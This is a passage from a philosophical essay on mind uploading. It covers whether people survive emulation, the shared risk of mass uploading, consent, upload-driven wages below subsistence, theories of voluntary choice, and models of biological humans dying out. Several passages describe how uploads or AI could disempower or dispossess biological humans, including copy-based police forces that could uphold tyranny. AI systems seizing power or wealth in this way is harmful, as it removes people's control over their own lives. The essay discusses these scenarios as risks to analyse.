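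Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill, and the last column shows how strongly their situation favors it. Even someone who thinks uploading is almost certainly fatal could reasonably try it on her last day. But Agar expects such cases to be rare. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that treatments will one day raise life expectancy by more than a year each year, and Agar thinks this is likely to happen before uploading, which requires a complete understanding of the brain. If he is wrong about the order, most candidates for uploading will be old or ill, and his argument will apply to few of them.

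On these figures, a healthy person also seems better off waiting to upload. If the woman lives out her 500 years and uploads at the end, she gets the biological years for certain and still has a chance of the uploaded ones. The danger is an accident that destroys her brain before it can be scanned. If she values each year equally and is 80 per cent sure of surviving the scan, waiting is worse once the chance of such an accident rises above about one in sixteen, which is a low risk over five centuries. If she values the uploaded life at 1,000 biological years, waiting is better unless the chance is above 62.5 per cent.

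This matters for extinction because people who wait have time for children, so the species could continue even if everyone eventually uploaded.

### Why asking the uploads doesn't help

A clinic could introduce its customers to thousands of people who had already uploaded. The uploaded people would say that they felt fine, that it was like waking from a nap, and that they wished they had done it sooner. Kurzweil expects such testimony to persuade people, and he is probably right.

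Uploads' reports that they survived should not change anyone's mind about whether people survive uploading. Accurate emulations of people who expected to survive will say they survived whether or not those people did, because the emulations copy the brain processes that produce such reports. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people survive should therefore still think so after talking to one upload or a billion. Agar adds that the uploads needn't be lying, because if Searle is right, they will go through the machine equivalent of looking inward and find what seems to be overwhelming evidence of consciousness.

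One respondent to the survey by McKenzie and colleagues noted that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast will be enthusiastic by definition, while an emulation of someone with philosophical reservations may be unhappy to learn what it is. Enthusiasts would presumably upload first, so early reports from uploads would be enthusiastic whether or not anyone had survived.

An upload's testimony can help check whether the emulation is accurate. If an upload couldn't recognise her brother or had lost her sense of humour, the clinic would know that the scan had gone wrong. If 99.9 per cent of its uploads passed every test of memory and character, the clinic could truthfully advertise that figure, but customers could easily mistake it for a survival rate.

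Perhaps a test doesn't need a complete upload. Agar imagines surgeons replacing only the part of your brain that does arithmetic, then asking you whether multiplying five by five feels different. But when people multiply, they are hardly aware of anything except the answer. If the implant delivered 25 to the rest of your brain in the usual way, you would have nothing unusual to report, even if the implant had done no thinking.

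We have reason to think other humans are conscious, even though we can't prove it, because they have brains like ours and came into the world as we did. An upload is organised like us but made of different material, and the dispute is about which of these matters. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains, the belief that the process kills them will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". This prediction is quite plausible, but the doubts would disappear because people had got used to uploads, without any new evidence that uploaders survive.

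A conscious upload would know that it was conscious, though nobody else could check this. It would not know that it was the person who had lain down in the scanner, because a replica would remember doing so just as vividly.

### A risk that everyone shares

Medical risks are mostly independent from one patient to the next. If eight billion people had an operation with a 50 per cent death rate, about four billion would die. The risk in uploading is different because it depends on a general fact about minds. Practically everybody survives if emulations of this kind can be conscious and can be the people who were scanned, and otherwise nobody does. A 50 per cent chance of survival therefore means a 50 per cent chance that all eight billion people die.

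A person who cares only about herself has no reason to mind the shared risk, since her own chance of dying is 50 per cent either way. It might even appeal to a couple, because they would either both survive or both die. But it should worry anyone who cares whether there are people in the future, because a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies is much worse for humanity than the certainty that half of us will.

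It also undermines the usual way of introducing a dangerous treatment. Surgeons begin with a few patients, count the deaths, and improve the technique or abandon it. Uploading a thousand volunteers first would reveal faulty scans, but not whether the volunteers had survived. If the procedure killed all of them, the trial would still look successful, and the clinic would go on to upload everyone else.

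Some methods of uploading might kill people while others don't. Gradual uploading might preserve people even if destructive uploading doesn't, or emulation might work on one type of computer and not another. If people used different methods, they would be less likely to all make the same fatal mistake. But people choosing for themselves would tend to use the same method, because they would want the cheapest reliable one and would probably choose whichever their friends had used.

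Individual consent does not adequately cover the risk that mass uploading would kill everyone. Someone may accept a 20 per cent risk to their own life and still be appalled by a 20 per cent risk that everyone will die. If eight billion people each accept the first risk, together they create something close to the second, although none of them has agreed to it.

### Choosing something you can't imagine

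In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful, and that you can't understand what it is like until you do it yourself. Paul argues that you can't weigh this option in the normal way, because you can't assign a value to an experience you can't imagine. Becoming a vampire may also change what you value, so you would judge the outcome by different preferences from the ones you had when you chose. She thinks having a first child is similar.

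If Paul is right, nobody could fill in the table above. The woman cannot know whether life as an upload is worth 10,000 biological years to her or 550. How serious this is depends on what the clinic offers. A virtual copy of her own flat, with the same neighbours and a body that gets tired, might be less of a change than moving to another country. Becoming a million times more intelligent would be as alien as becoming a vampire.

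Reports from uploads can't show that anyone survives, but they have some value. If uploaders do survive, the uploads' complaints and recommendations are evidence of how people like it afterwards, just as parents' reports are evidence about parenthood. Paul would say that the woman learns from this how other people reacted, not how she would. That limits the evidence, but we make many sensible decisions on evidence of this sort.

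Paul suggests that we can choose such experiences to discover what they are like. This reason works for parents, who will certainly find out, but an uploader finds out only if she survives. If she doesn't, she has given up her life without learning what uploading is like.

People can still give valid consent to uploading. A man deaf from birth can consent to a cochlear implant without knowing what sounds are like, provided he understands that he doesn't know. Paul's argument casts doubt on whether uploading can be a rational choice, which is a separate question from whether carrying it out would wrong the uploader.

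### What practitioners and the public believe

In 2025 McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of reviving people later. They invited 46 people and received 22 replies. One question asked whether an optimal emulation of the respondent's own brain, or of the brain of someone they knew who had signed up for preservation, would be revival, with continuity of experience. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not.

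So 73 per cent were at least inclined to think they would survive. The sample is tiny, and the researchers recruited people through conference speakers and their own professional networks, so it is likely to be more hopeful than neuroscientists in general. The figure also combines people who "mostly" expected to survive with people who "fully" expected to, an important difference when the procedure might kill them. Most strikingly, five of 22 people in a field that aims to revive the dead doubted that even a perfect emulation would revive them. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of people interested in cryonics (preservation at very low temperatures), in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

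Evidence about everybody else comes mainly from a Finnish research group. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants: 268 Americans recruited online, two groups of 160 and 221 visitors to a public library near Helsinki, and 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations. Everyone read a story in which tiny machines replace a scientist's neurons one by one and copy their functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated how acceptable his actions were.

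People who knew a lot of science fiction approved of uploading more, and people who cared strongly about moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters approved less. In the third study, people who were more afraid of death approved slightly more. It made no detectable difference whether the scientist's heart stopped along with his brain, or whether he moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. The participants were volunteers and younger than the average Finn. The best statistical model explained about a third of the variation in their answers.

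Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people don't see uploading as a form of death or suicide, but their evidence is weak. Participants read a story in which a scientist wakes up in the computer, so they judged a case in which uploading had apparently worked. The researchers also chose a destructive procedure to avoid the complication of a living original beside his copy, so participants never had to consider the case that makes many people doubt that the copy is the original.

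The researchers may also have reported the link between attitudes to suicide and uploading backwards. They say that people who condemned suicide approved of uploading more, and take this as a sign that these people didn't regard uploading as suicide. But they also write that higher scores on their scale mean greater approval of suicide, and all four of its statements favour permitting it. If that description is correct, people who tolerated suicide were more tolerant of uploading. That might be because they thought the scientist had killed himself and saw nothing wrong with it, or because they were more permissive in general. The association also disappeared when the researchers took account of participants' other moral concerns.

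A larger follow-up, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), used a similar story with 1,007 people. Average approval on a seven-point scale was 4.58 among those who believed there was no afterlife, 4.21 among those who were uncertain and 3.91 among believers. All three averages are near the middle of the scale, so belief in an afterlife made some difference but hardly divided people into supporters and opponents. Neither study asked participants whether they thought the scientist had survived, so we still don't know how many ordinary people would think they were agreeing to die.

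### Consenting to a procedure that may kill you

The moral weight of consent depends on what the person knew. If a clinic hides from a healthy woman of forty that experts disagree about whether people survive uploading, her signature doesn't waive her claim against being killed. If it explains that experts disagree and that nobody can test who is right, she can accept the risk, as a patient can accept a dangerous transplant. If the procedure then kills her, she has still lost her life, but it is hard to see how the technician wronged her.

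A mass upload would probably involve a third situation, in which everyone believes that uploading preserves people and everyone is wrong. An eighteenth-century patient who agreed to be bled believed, as his doctor did, that it would help. We don't blame the doctor much, but we also don't say that the patient agreed to an early death. Likewise, shared ignorance would excuse the technicians, but it wouldn't mean that billions of people had chosen to die. If Chalmers is right that doubts about survival will come to seem ridiculous, clinics may have a duty to keep explaining those doubts to customers who no longer want to hear them.

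The law gives people much less freedom to agree to their own deaths than the waiver model does. In most countries, killing an adult who asks to die is a crime. In Germany, killing someone at their express and earnest request carries a prison sentence of six months to five years, which is less than for other intentional killings. Such laws already constrain biostasis practitioners. McKenzie and colleagues note that the best preservation would start before a doctor declares the patient dead, but that in every jurisdiction they know of, the law requires practitioners to wait. Before anyone could legally run an uploading clinic, legislators would have to decide either that destroying a brain to emulate it isn't killing, which would mean taking a side in the philosophical dispute, or that it is a kind of killing they should allow.

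Assisted dying is the obvious model for the second option. Under the Dutch law that took effect in 2002, a doctor must be satisfied that the patient's request is voluntary and well considered, that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and that there is no reasonable alternative. Oregon requires a diagnosis of an illness that will probably kill the patient within six months, and the patient must take the drug herself. Both laws require more than consent, so a healthy person who was curious about being an upload would not qualify under either.

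For a terminally ill person, uploading compares well with assisted dying, because at worst they die at about the same time and at best they don't die at all. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that Nectome, an American start-up, hoped to use California's assisted-dying law to embalm the brains of terminally ill people under anaesthetic, so that someone might one day upload them. The procedure would certainly kill them. Anyone who accepts assisted dying for these patients has little reason to object to uploading them, as long as nobody exaggerates their chances of survival.

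The comparison fits healthy people less well because they are trying to live. They are more like patients who want dangerous surgery, which surgeons perform only if they expect the benefit to justify the risk and nothing safer would do. On the optimistic figures in the table, uploading could meet the first condition even for a healthy woman, but it would usually fail the second, since she could wait.

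On the other hand, societies do let healthy adults risk their lives for reasons others find foolish, such as climbing a mountain. The difference is that no one else does anything to the climber. If the uploader started the scanner herself, as assisted-dying patients in Oregon take the drug themselves, it would no longer be clear that anyone else had killed her, and many countries have stopped punishing attempted suicide. This might resolve the legal problem, but it would not protect people who start the scanner because they have been misinformed or see no other way to live.

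## Is the choice free if biological people cannot earn a living?

Some people might upload because they can't afford food, which an upload doesn't need. Robin Hanson expects uploads to push wages far below the cost of keeping a human body alive, which could make this a very common reason. If he is right, people who live by their work would have to find another income, upload or starve. A mass upload could then happen without anyone making a threat, and it would be much less surprising if 99 people in 100 chose it.

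### How uploads would push down wages

Hanson (1994) supposes in *If Uploads Come First* that uploading arrives before anyone can design a machine with human-level intelligence. Human work is then still valuable, and so is an upload who can do it.

Suppose a contract lawyer uploads. If she agrees, anyone can copy her for the price of the hardware. Each copy already knows contract law, whereas a biological lawyer takes about 25 years to raise and train. An investor can lend a copy the money for its computer and collect repayments from its wages. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree to this if she expected the copy's life to be worth living, even in debt.

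As long as copies can earn more than that minimum, someone gains by making another, and each new lawyer lowers the price of legal work. Wages would fall even if most uploads refused to copy themselves or to work for so little, because the few who agreed could multiply until they filled the jobs. Pay for contract lawyers would soon be close to the lowest wage that even one competent upload would accept, and a large share of the lawyers would be copies of that upload. Other trades would follow, since investors could pay for copies to learn them. Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies.

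The process also favours people who don't ask for much. Uploads who enjoy life even when it is hard would make the most copies, so most uploads would come to be like them. Wages eventually approach the cost of running an upload, mainly hardware, energy and cooling. A biological lawyer who does the same work gets the same pay, but has to buy food and housing with it.

James Hughes, a bioethicist, once summarised Hanson's argument as a prediction that most people would lose their jobs because uploads would be so much more capable. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hanson corrected him: "My main argument was that uploads will cost much less". The difference matters because a person might catch up with a more capable rival by studying harder, but a biological accountant who is exactly as good as an uploaded one still can't live on the upload's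 wage, which Hanson suggested might be as low as $1 a year.

Hughes wanted laws to protect wages, such as minimum wages, limits on working hours and limits on copying. Hanson replied with an example in which running an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An upload starting a business with 10,000 employees would pay $1,000,000 a year if he obeyed the law. He could instead make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, hide the computers, and expect none of the copies to complain. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages more than tenfold. In his example that would be $10 a year, which is too little to help a biological worker. He and Hughes agreed that such regulation would require some form of global governance.

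### Would wages really fall below the cost of food?

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion from standard economics. It defines artificial general intelligence as technology that can replace human workers in every task, and uploads with good robot bodies would fit that definition.

The essay uses a common formula for what an economy produces, Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land (chosen only for illustration), if uploads multiply the workforce by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 6 per cent of its old level, because a thousand times as many workers share the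 same factories and land. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage still halves, because the amount of land is fixed. A would then have to double to keep wages where they were.

Epoch AI thinks that artificial workers could speed up invention enough to raise human wages for many years. But invention can't continue at a steady rate forever. Even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy limit production. In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. Artificial workers remove that floor because they can keep working for less than a human needs to buy food.

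Economists often answer such fears with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Epoch AI replies that the principle guarantees people some job but not one that pays enough to live on.

The essay puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These are one person's guesses, and they allow for regulation, customers who prefer to deal with humans, and people's reluctance to let machines govern or manage. Wages fall much faster in Hanson's scenario because he expects the upload population to grow faster than wealth. A decline over a century would give people time to save and governments time to act, but if wages fell within a year or two, many people would have to decide about uploading under immediate financial pressure.

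### A comfortable retirement, or dispossession

Low wages need not make biological people poor, because they start out owning everything. Hanson advised them in 1994 to diversify. Someone with shares in the companies that lend to uploads could stop working and grow richer. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects uploads to crowd into a few hot, dense cities while biological people hold most of the rest of the Earth and live comfortably on investments in an economy that doubles every month or faster. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* describes biological people as a shrinking but fantastically rich class, who might spend enough on a cheeseburger to keep thousands of uploads in luxury for a lifetime.

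Hanson writes that in a world where robots do every job, people "without sufficient assets, insurance, or charity could starve". In the 1994 essay he says that if voters demanded action, politicians should tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning uploading.

Even people with assets might lose them. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a critic of the book thinks that very clever uploads would find a way to take biological people's income, and that we would then die out unless they gave us welfare. Hughes's objection was more political. Although his mutual funds might do well, he felt that unaccountable elites would still determine his future, and he wanted a guaranteed basic income.

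Hanson hopes uploads would leave our savings alone because we rarely kill retired people and take theirs. Uploads who respect property would also have reason to protect ours, since a rule that allowed confiscation could later be used against them. Retired uploads, who would save money by running slowly, would want the same protection. The critic's argument is too quick, because courts and police mostly stop clever people today from taking the savings of less clever people. But pensioners are safe partly because younger people expect to grow old, and no upload expects to become biological. Hanson also thinks a typical upload would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Two weeks for a biological person would then be about 38 years for the uploads, which is long enough to change the law, hear the appeals and sell that person's house.

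### An illustration in dollars

Suppose, for illustration, that a biological person needs $10,000 a year, an upload needs $1,000, and competition has pushed the wage down to $1,000. A biological worker would then be $9,000 a year short, which she could cover with $180,000 invested at 5 per cent. If governments instead paid all eight billion people $10,000 a year, it would cost $80 trillion a year. That would be 8 per cent of output in an upload economy that produced $1,000 trillion a year, more than eight times what the world produces now. Rich countries already spend around a fifth of their national income on pensions, health care and benefits.

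So such an economy could easily feed everyone, but it might not. Suppose its capital is worth four times its yearly output, or $4,000 trillion, and the poorest half of humanity owns 2 per cent of it, about the same share as of the world's wealth today. These four billion people would own an average of $20,000 each, which would earn them $1,000 a year. If they also earned a wage of $1,000, they would have a fifth of what they needed to stay alive. If they uploaded, their investment income alone would cover their costs. Half of humanity could then stay alive only by uploading, even though 8 per cent of output would be enough to feed everyone.

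A 5 per cent return is very low by Hanson's standards. If investments doubled every month, $750 would be enough, because it would earn another $750 every month, or $9,000 a year. After seven months, the $80 trillion would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of output. Even people with modest savings would therefore do well if they held assets that shared in the growth. People who owned nothing, or who had put everything into assets that didn't share in it, would be in danger.

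The cost of living might also rise above $10,000. Epoch AI points out that land can grow food or hold computers, so a large enough artificial population could make food expensive. If the cost rose to $100,000 a person, supporting everyone would take 80 per cent of output. If most uploads ran in a few countries, those countries would collect the tax revenue, and people elsewhere might depend on foreign aid. Rich countries currently give well under 1 per cent of their national income in aid.

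### Who would make sure the money kept coming?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose the power to secure even a payment that the economy could easily afford. It discusses artificial intelligence in general, but much of the argument applies to uploads. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, work and serve in the army. In "rentier states", which live on oil or other outside income, governments depend less on their people and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed upload companies and employed uploads as soldiers and police would hardly need its biological citizens. Those citizens could not usefully strike, and a revolt would probably fail.

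A basic income could make this worse. If citizens no longer pay taxes and depend on the state for food, the state gains power over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the problem of making the economy serve people becomes one of making the state serve them. They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Biological people on a basic income might live very well for decades while relatively disempowered, with little to stop them from sliding into absolute disempowerment.

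*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair criticism of a forecast, but mass uploading already presupposes the technology. A better objection is that some governments with oil money treat their citizens generously. Norway is the obvious example, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that biological people should secure their income while governments still need them.

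Uploads might also protect biological people because they were once biological themselves. If each person uploaded once, most uploads would have biological friends or relatives for a generation or two. But Hanson expects trillions of uploads, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. Someone's uploaded aunt would care about him, but she would have little influence among trillions of uploads.

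### What the worker would be choosing

In the future Hanson describes, an ordinary worker who uploads to escape hunger may not get a job. Employers can copy the best lawyer or programmer as often as they like, so they have little reason to hire her. Uploading helps her mainly by lowering her cost of living.

If she does have to compete, it could be very unpleasant. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer could save an upload when it was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. This could multiply output several times over, but only if the copies didn't resist deletion. Groups of related uploads who would sacrifice themselves for a shared purpose would therefore have an advantage over uploads who wanted to go on living. With wages already close to the cost of hardware,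 even a modest advantage would let these groups outbid the others for the computers that uploads need to exist.

A country could ban such practices. Shulman thinks that if economies were doubling every few weeks, a country that allowed them might quickly become much more powerful than its neighbours, which might then drop their bans to keep up.

Hanson disagrees about how much self-sacrifice this requires. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same benefits. Before being copied, an upload could agree to the copy's terms, including that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. This would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but wouldn't require devotion to a group. He is probably right that contracts can provide much of the benefit, but a worker who uploads without savings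 would not be much better off, because she stops running when her money runs out either way.

An upload with little money could make it last by running more slowly. Slate Star Codex gives the example of someone who has $10 and would cost $100 a year to run at normal speed. At a thousandth of that speed she would cost 10 cents a year, which $10 in bonds paying 1 per cent would cover indefinitely. She would experience one week about every twenty years, so a baby she saw on Monday would be an adult by her next Monday. This is much better than starving, but very few people would choose it if they had a decent alternative.

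### When is a choice voluntary?

By the least demanding definition, a choice is voluntary if the person preferred it to her other options. A 2015 essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* says that even someone who performs sexual services to avoid a beating does so voluntarily, though not "euvoluntarily", a term for choices that are voluntary in a fuller sense. By this definition, almost any mass upload would be voluntary unless someone physically forced people into the scanners. Philosophers have proposed several fuller definitions.

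Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when other people's actions limit someone's options, the resulting choice is non-voluntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry and who agree on how attractive everybody is. The most attractive pair marry, then the next pair, until the last man and woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick said their choice is still voluntary because everybody else had a right to marry as they wished. He applied the same reasoning to a worker who must take an unpleasant job or starve.

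G. A. Cohen objected that, on Nozick's account, a burglar whom a judge justly sends to prison is not forced to be there. Cohen thought that when we say someone was forced to do something, we usually mean that he had no acceptable alternative, even if he had others. Serena Olsaretti turned this into a definition in *The Concept of Voluntariness*. She held that a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, and that an objective standard of well-being determines which alternatives are acceptable. In one of her examples, a woman wants to leave a city in the desert and no one is stopping her, but she would die on the way. She stays only for that reason, so she does not stay voluntarily.

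Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, also argues that definitions like Nozick's undermine the case for free markets built on them. Someone who defends a market outcome because everyone chose it can't define "chose" as "acted while nobody violated anyone's rights", because they were trying to show that the market respects people's rights. Likewise, if "everyone agreed" to mass uploading only means that no one broke the rules, we still have to ask whether the rules were fair.

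Econlib's review essay *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* objects that acceptability comes in degrees, while a choice is either voluntary or not. This is a problem for lawmakers, since an income of $9,900 a year can't be much worse than $10,000. But we draw lines on a scale in many other cases, such as adulthood, and starvation is clearly unacceptable wherever the exact line falls.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous person, one who shapes her own life, needs an adequate range of options. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive, and whose only choices are when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. He also imagined a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Her choices are important, but they all have to be about staying alive. Raz held that neither person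 is autonomous.

Alan Wertheimer asked whether somebody coerces the person who chooses. According to E-IR's *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*, people generally accept that threats are coercive but disagree about offers. In *Coercion* (1987), Wertheimer argued that a proposal coerces someone only if making it is wrong and she has no reasonable alternative to accepting it. A surgeon who tells a patient that he will die unless she amputates his leg is not coercing him. A robber who threatens to kill a man unless he hands over his money is coercing him, because the man is entitled to keep both his money and his life. Wertheimer doubted that genuine offers can coerce, however desperate the person who accepts, though they can be exploitative.

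### Four people at the clinic

The table applies these accounts to four people who ask a clinic to upload them: a rich enthusiast, a warehouse worker whose wage doesn't cover food, a father whose children have uploaded, and a woman whose friends have all uploaded. All four understand the procedure and the doubts about whether a person survives it.

| | Rich enthusiast | Worker facing hunger | Father of uploaded children | Woman whose friends have left |
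|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless violations of her rights made her poor | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Cohen and Olsaretti | Voluntary | Not voluntary | Probably voluntary | Depends how isolated she is |
| Raz | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous if he has other good options | Doubtful |
| Wertheimer | Not coerced | Coerced only if someone wrongly withholds what she is owed | Not coerced | Not coerced |

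Suppose the enthusiast lost her fortune the day before her appointment and went anyway, for the same reasons. Under Olsaretti's definition, her choice would still be voluntary, because poverty wasn't why she made it. Oddly, two equally poor people could therefore sign the same form, one voluntarily and one not. The clinic would struggle to tell them apart, because someone uploading out of need has good reason to sound enthusiastic.

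Even if the worker's choice is not voluntary, the clinic does not necessarily wrong her. A patient who needs an amputation has no acceptable alternative either, but his consent is valid and the surgeon should operate. The clinic may likewise be helping the worker more than anyone else is. Her complaint is against whoever should have given her another way to live, probably her government. A mass upload could therefore involve a great injustice even if everyone gave valid consent and no clinic wronged anyone.

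The forced choice may also be worse for the worker. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* discusses Olsaretti's argument about people forced to do something that would normally be good for them, such as a woman who swims in a lake only to avoid a severe punishment. If something benefits us fully only when we welcome it, she gets little from the swim. The worker might similarly resent a life that the enthusiast loves. But this is only a tendency, as many refugees who had no choice about leaving home have come to love the countries that took them in.

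Suppose the government offers the worker free uploading and $1,000 a year to run on, but no food. Wertheimer would call this coercion if the government owes her enough to live on as a biological human, because it would then be threatening to withhold what is hers. If it owes her nothing, it is making a generous offer. Hanson and Hughes both think that refusing to upload weakens a poor person's claim to help. Hanson argues that uploads are cheaper to assist, while Hughes compares someone who refuses to a disabled person who turns down a cure and then asks for special accommodation.

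The comparison might work if uploading were as safe as a hearing aid, but uploading may kill the people who choose it. Someone who declined an operation with a 20 per cent death rate would not lose her claim to a pension. As long as reasonable people doubt that they would survive, a government that saves $9,000 a year by making uploading the only way to get help is asking the poor to take a risk of death that the rich can avoid. If the doubts disappeared, Hanson and Hughes would have a stronger case, but it would not settle whether people have a right to remain biological.

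The father has enough money. His children run at a thousand times his speed, so when he pauses for a minute on the phone, they wait nearly 17 hours. They could slow down to talk to him, and if they do so regularly, staying biological may be an acceptable alternative. If they don't, he loses them almost as completely as if they had died, and an objective account of well-being should count that as a serious loss. The children are probably within their rights either way. Even if they told him they would stop calling unless he uploaded, Wertheimer would probably see this as cruel but not coercive. If he then uploaded, Olsaretti could still say he did so only because the alternative was unbearable.

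The woman whose friends have left resembles Nozick's last couple. Her friends did not owe her their company, and each had a right to go. But nobody can sing in a choir alone, and Raz thought that many valuable options depend on other people sharing them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar as AI becomes part of culture. The more social life takes place through AI, the more people lose by staying out, and eventually there may be no practical way to opt out.

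Such pressure can build even if almost nobody wanted to upload. Suppose that among a hundred friends, one will upload whatever the others do, another will upload once one friend has gone, another once two have gone, and so on. The first departure leads to the second, the second to the third, and all hundred upload, though 99 would have stayed if the first had stayed. If the second person had been slightly more attached to biological life and had waited for two friends to go, only one of the hundred would have uploaded. A mass upload is therefore poor evidence that most people preferred it, since the first few may have been keen and the others may have followed only because they didn't want to be alone.

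### What would make the choice freer?

Nozick's main safeguard would be secure property. Governments would have to stop uploads from taking biological people's savings, punish clinics that lie, and return stolen wealth. These measures would protect the enthusiast but would not help a worker who owned nothing. However, Nozick also thought that nobody may take sole possession of something essential, such as the only waterhole in a desert, if that makes others worse off than if nobody owned it. If uploads bought so much farmland that biological people could not get food, even he might have to accept that they had broken this rule.

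On Cohen's and Olsaretti's view, everyone needs enough income to live as a biological human, whether or not they have had the chance to upload. In the illustration, that takes $80 trillion a year. Hanson would object that the same money could run 80 billion uploads, and that taxing uploads who live on $1,000 a year to support people who need $10,000 takes from the poorer group. If uploads are conscious, this is a serious objection and a good reason to tax the owners of capital first. Guaranteeing uploads enough to live on would be much harder, because a trillion of them at $1,000 each would use up the whole economy, and anyone could claim more by making copies.

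People may not have chosen freely even if any one of them could have found a way to stay biological. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with a key that will let out only one of them. Each is free to leave as long as the others don't try to, but the group is not free to leave. Biological people might be in the same position if customers still wanted ten million human nurses, musicians and priests, because any one worker might get one of these jobs but eight billion could not.

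On Raz's account, a free choice requires more than money. A person who could afford food but had no school for her children, no doctor who treated bodies and nobody to talk to would be rather like the man in the pit. Governments would need to maintain some communities with enough biological people to support hospitals, farms, schools and a choice of work and company. This would help the woman whose friends had left, who would gain little from more money.

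To prevent coercion in Wertheimer's sense, a law could forbid governments, employers and insurers from making anything they owe people conditional on uploading. People would need to settle what these institutions owe them before uploading became cheap, because afterwards governments would be tempted to claim they owed less.

All of this depends on somebody enforcing the rules long after biological people have lost their bargaining power. One option is to give each person the $180,000 at the start instead of $9,000 a year, so that their income doesn't depend on the result of every election. For eight billion people this would cost $1,440 trillion, nearly a year and a half of output, and each new child would need the same sum. Some people would lose their money, and the rest would be secure only while courts protected property.

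Shulman describes a police force made of copies of one carefully tested upload. Its values would never change, because operators would regularly replace the copies with fresh ones from the same saved state. He notes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Biological people could use it to guarantee their income, but only if they created it while they still had the power to choose its values, and a mistake would be very hard to undo.

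## What about people who refuse, and those who cannot choose?

A mass upload isn't complete while even one village of biological humans is still having children. Every population also includes infants and others who can't consent. Universal consent is therefore much harder to get than it sounds, and so is a world without biological humans if nobody is forced to upload.

### Would free choice ever bring the number to zero?

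Suppose a share p of each generation uploads before having children, and everyone else has R children each who survive to adulthood. A couple with two surviving children has one each, so R = 1 keeps the population level if no one uploads. Starting from N people, there are N × ((1 − p)R)ᵗ biological humans after t generations. People who upload after raising a family don't count towards p, because their children have already replaced them. The table shows roughly how many generations it would take to get from 8.2 billion people to fewer than one.

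| Share uploading before having children | R = 0.7 | R = 1 | R = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Never | Never |
| 50% | 22 | 33 | Never |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 | 7 |

An R of 0.7 means about 1.4 children per woman, close to the current average in the European Union. At that rate humanity would die out even if nobody uploaded, but it would take about 1,600 years. Robin Hanson reached the same figure in *The Insular Fertile Future*, on Overcoming Bias, by assuming that a population of seven billion halves every two generations.

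The model is only an illustration. It holds p and R constant for centuries, and it ignores the bad luck that would probably kill the last few hundred scattered people long before the formula reached one. Its most misleading assumption is that every family is equally likely to upload. Suppose instead that 99 per cent of people belong to families in which nine out of ten upload childless, while the other 1 per cent always refuse, raise their children to refuse, and have just enough children to replace themselves. The population would never fall below 82 million, even though about 89 per cent of the first generation would upload, a rate that in the model leads to extinction in ten or eleven generations. If the refusers had more children than they needed to replace themselves, the population would eventually start to grow.

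Some real communities behave rather like this. The Amish are Christians in North America who limit their use of modern technology. They numbered about 5,000 in 1920, according to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts them at 421,200, doubling about every 20 years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as adults. Five children per couple makes R 2.5, so even if everyone who left uploaded childless, each generation would be about 2.1 times as large as the last. The Amish would shrink only if more than 60 per cent of each generation left. At their current growth rate, they would number about 430 million in two centuries. They would run short of farmland well before that, but a smaller community could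 keep the species going.

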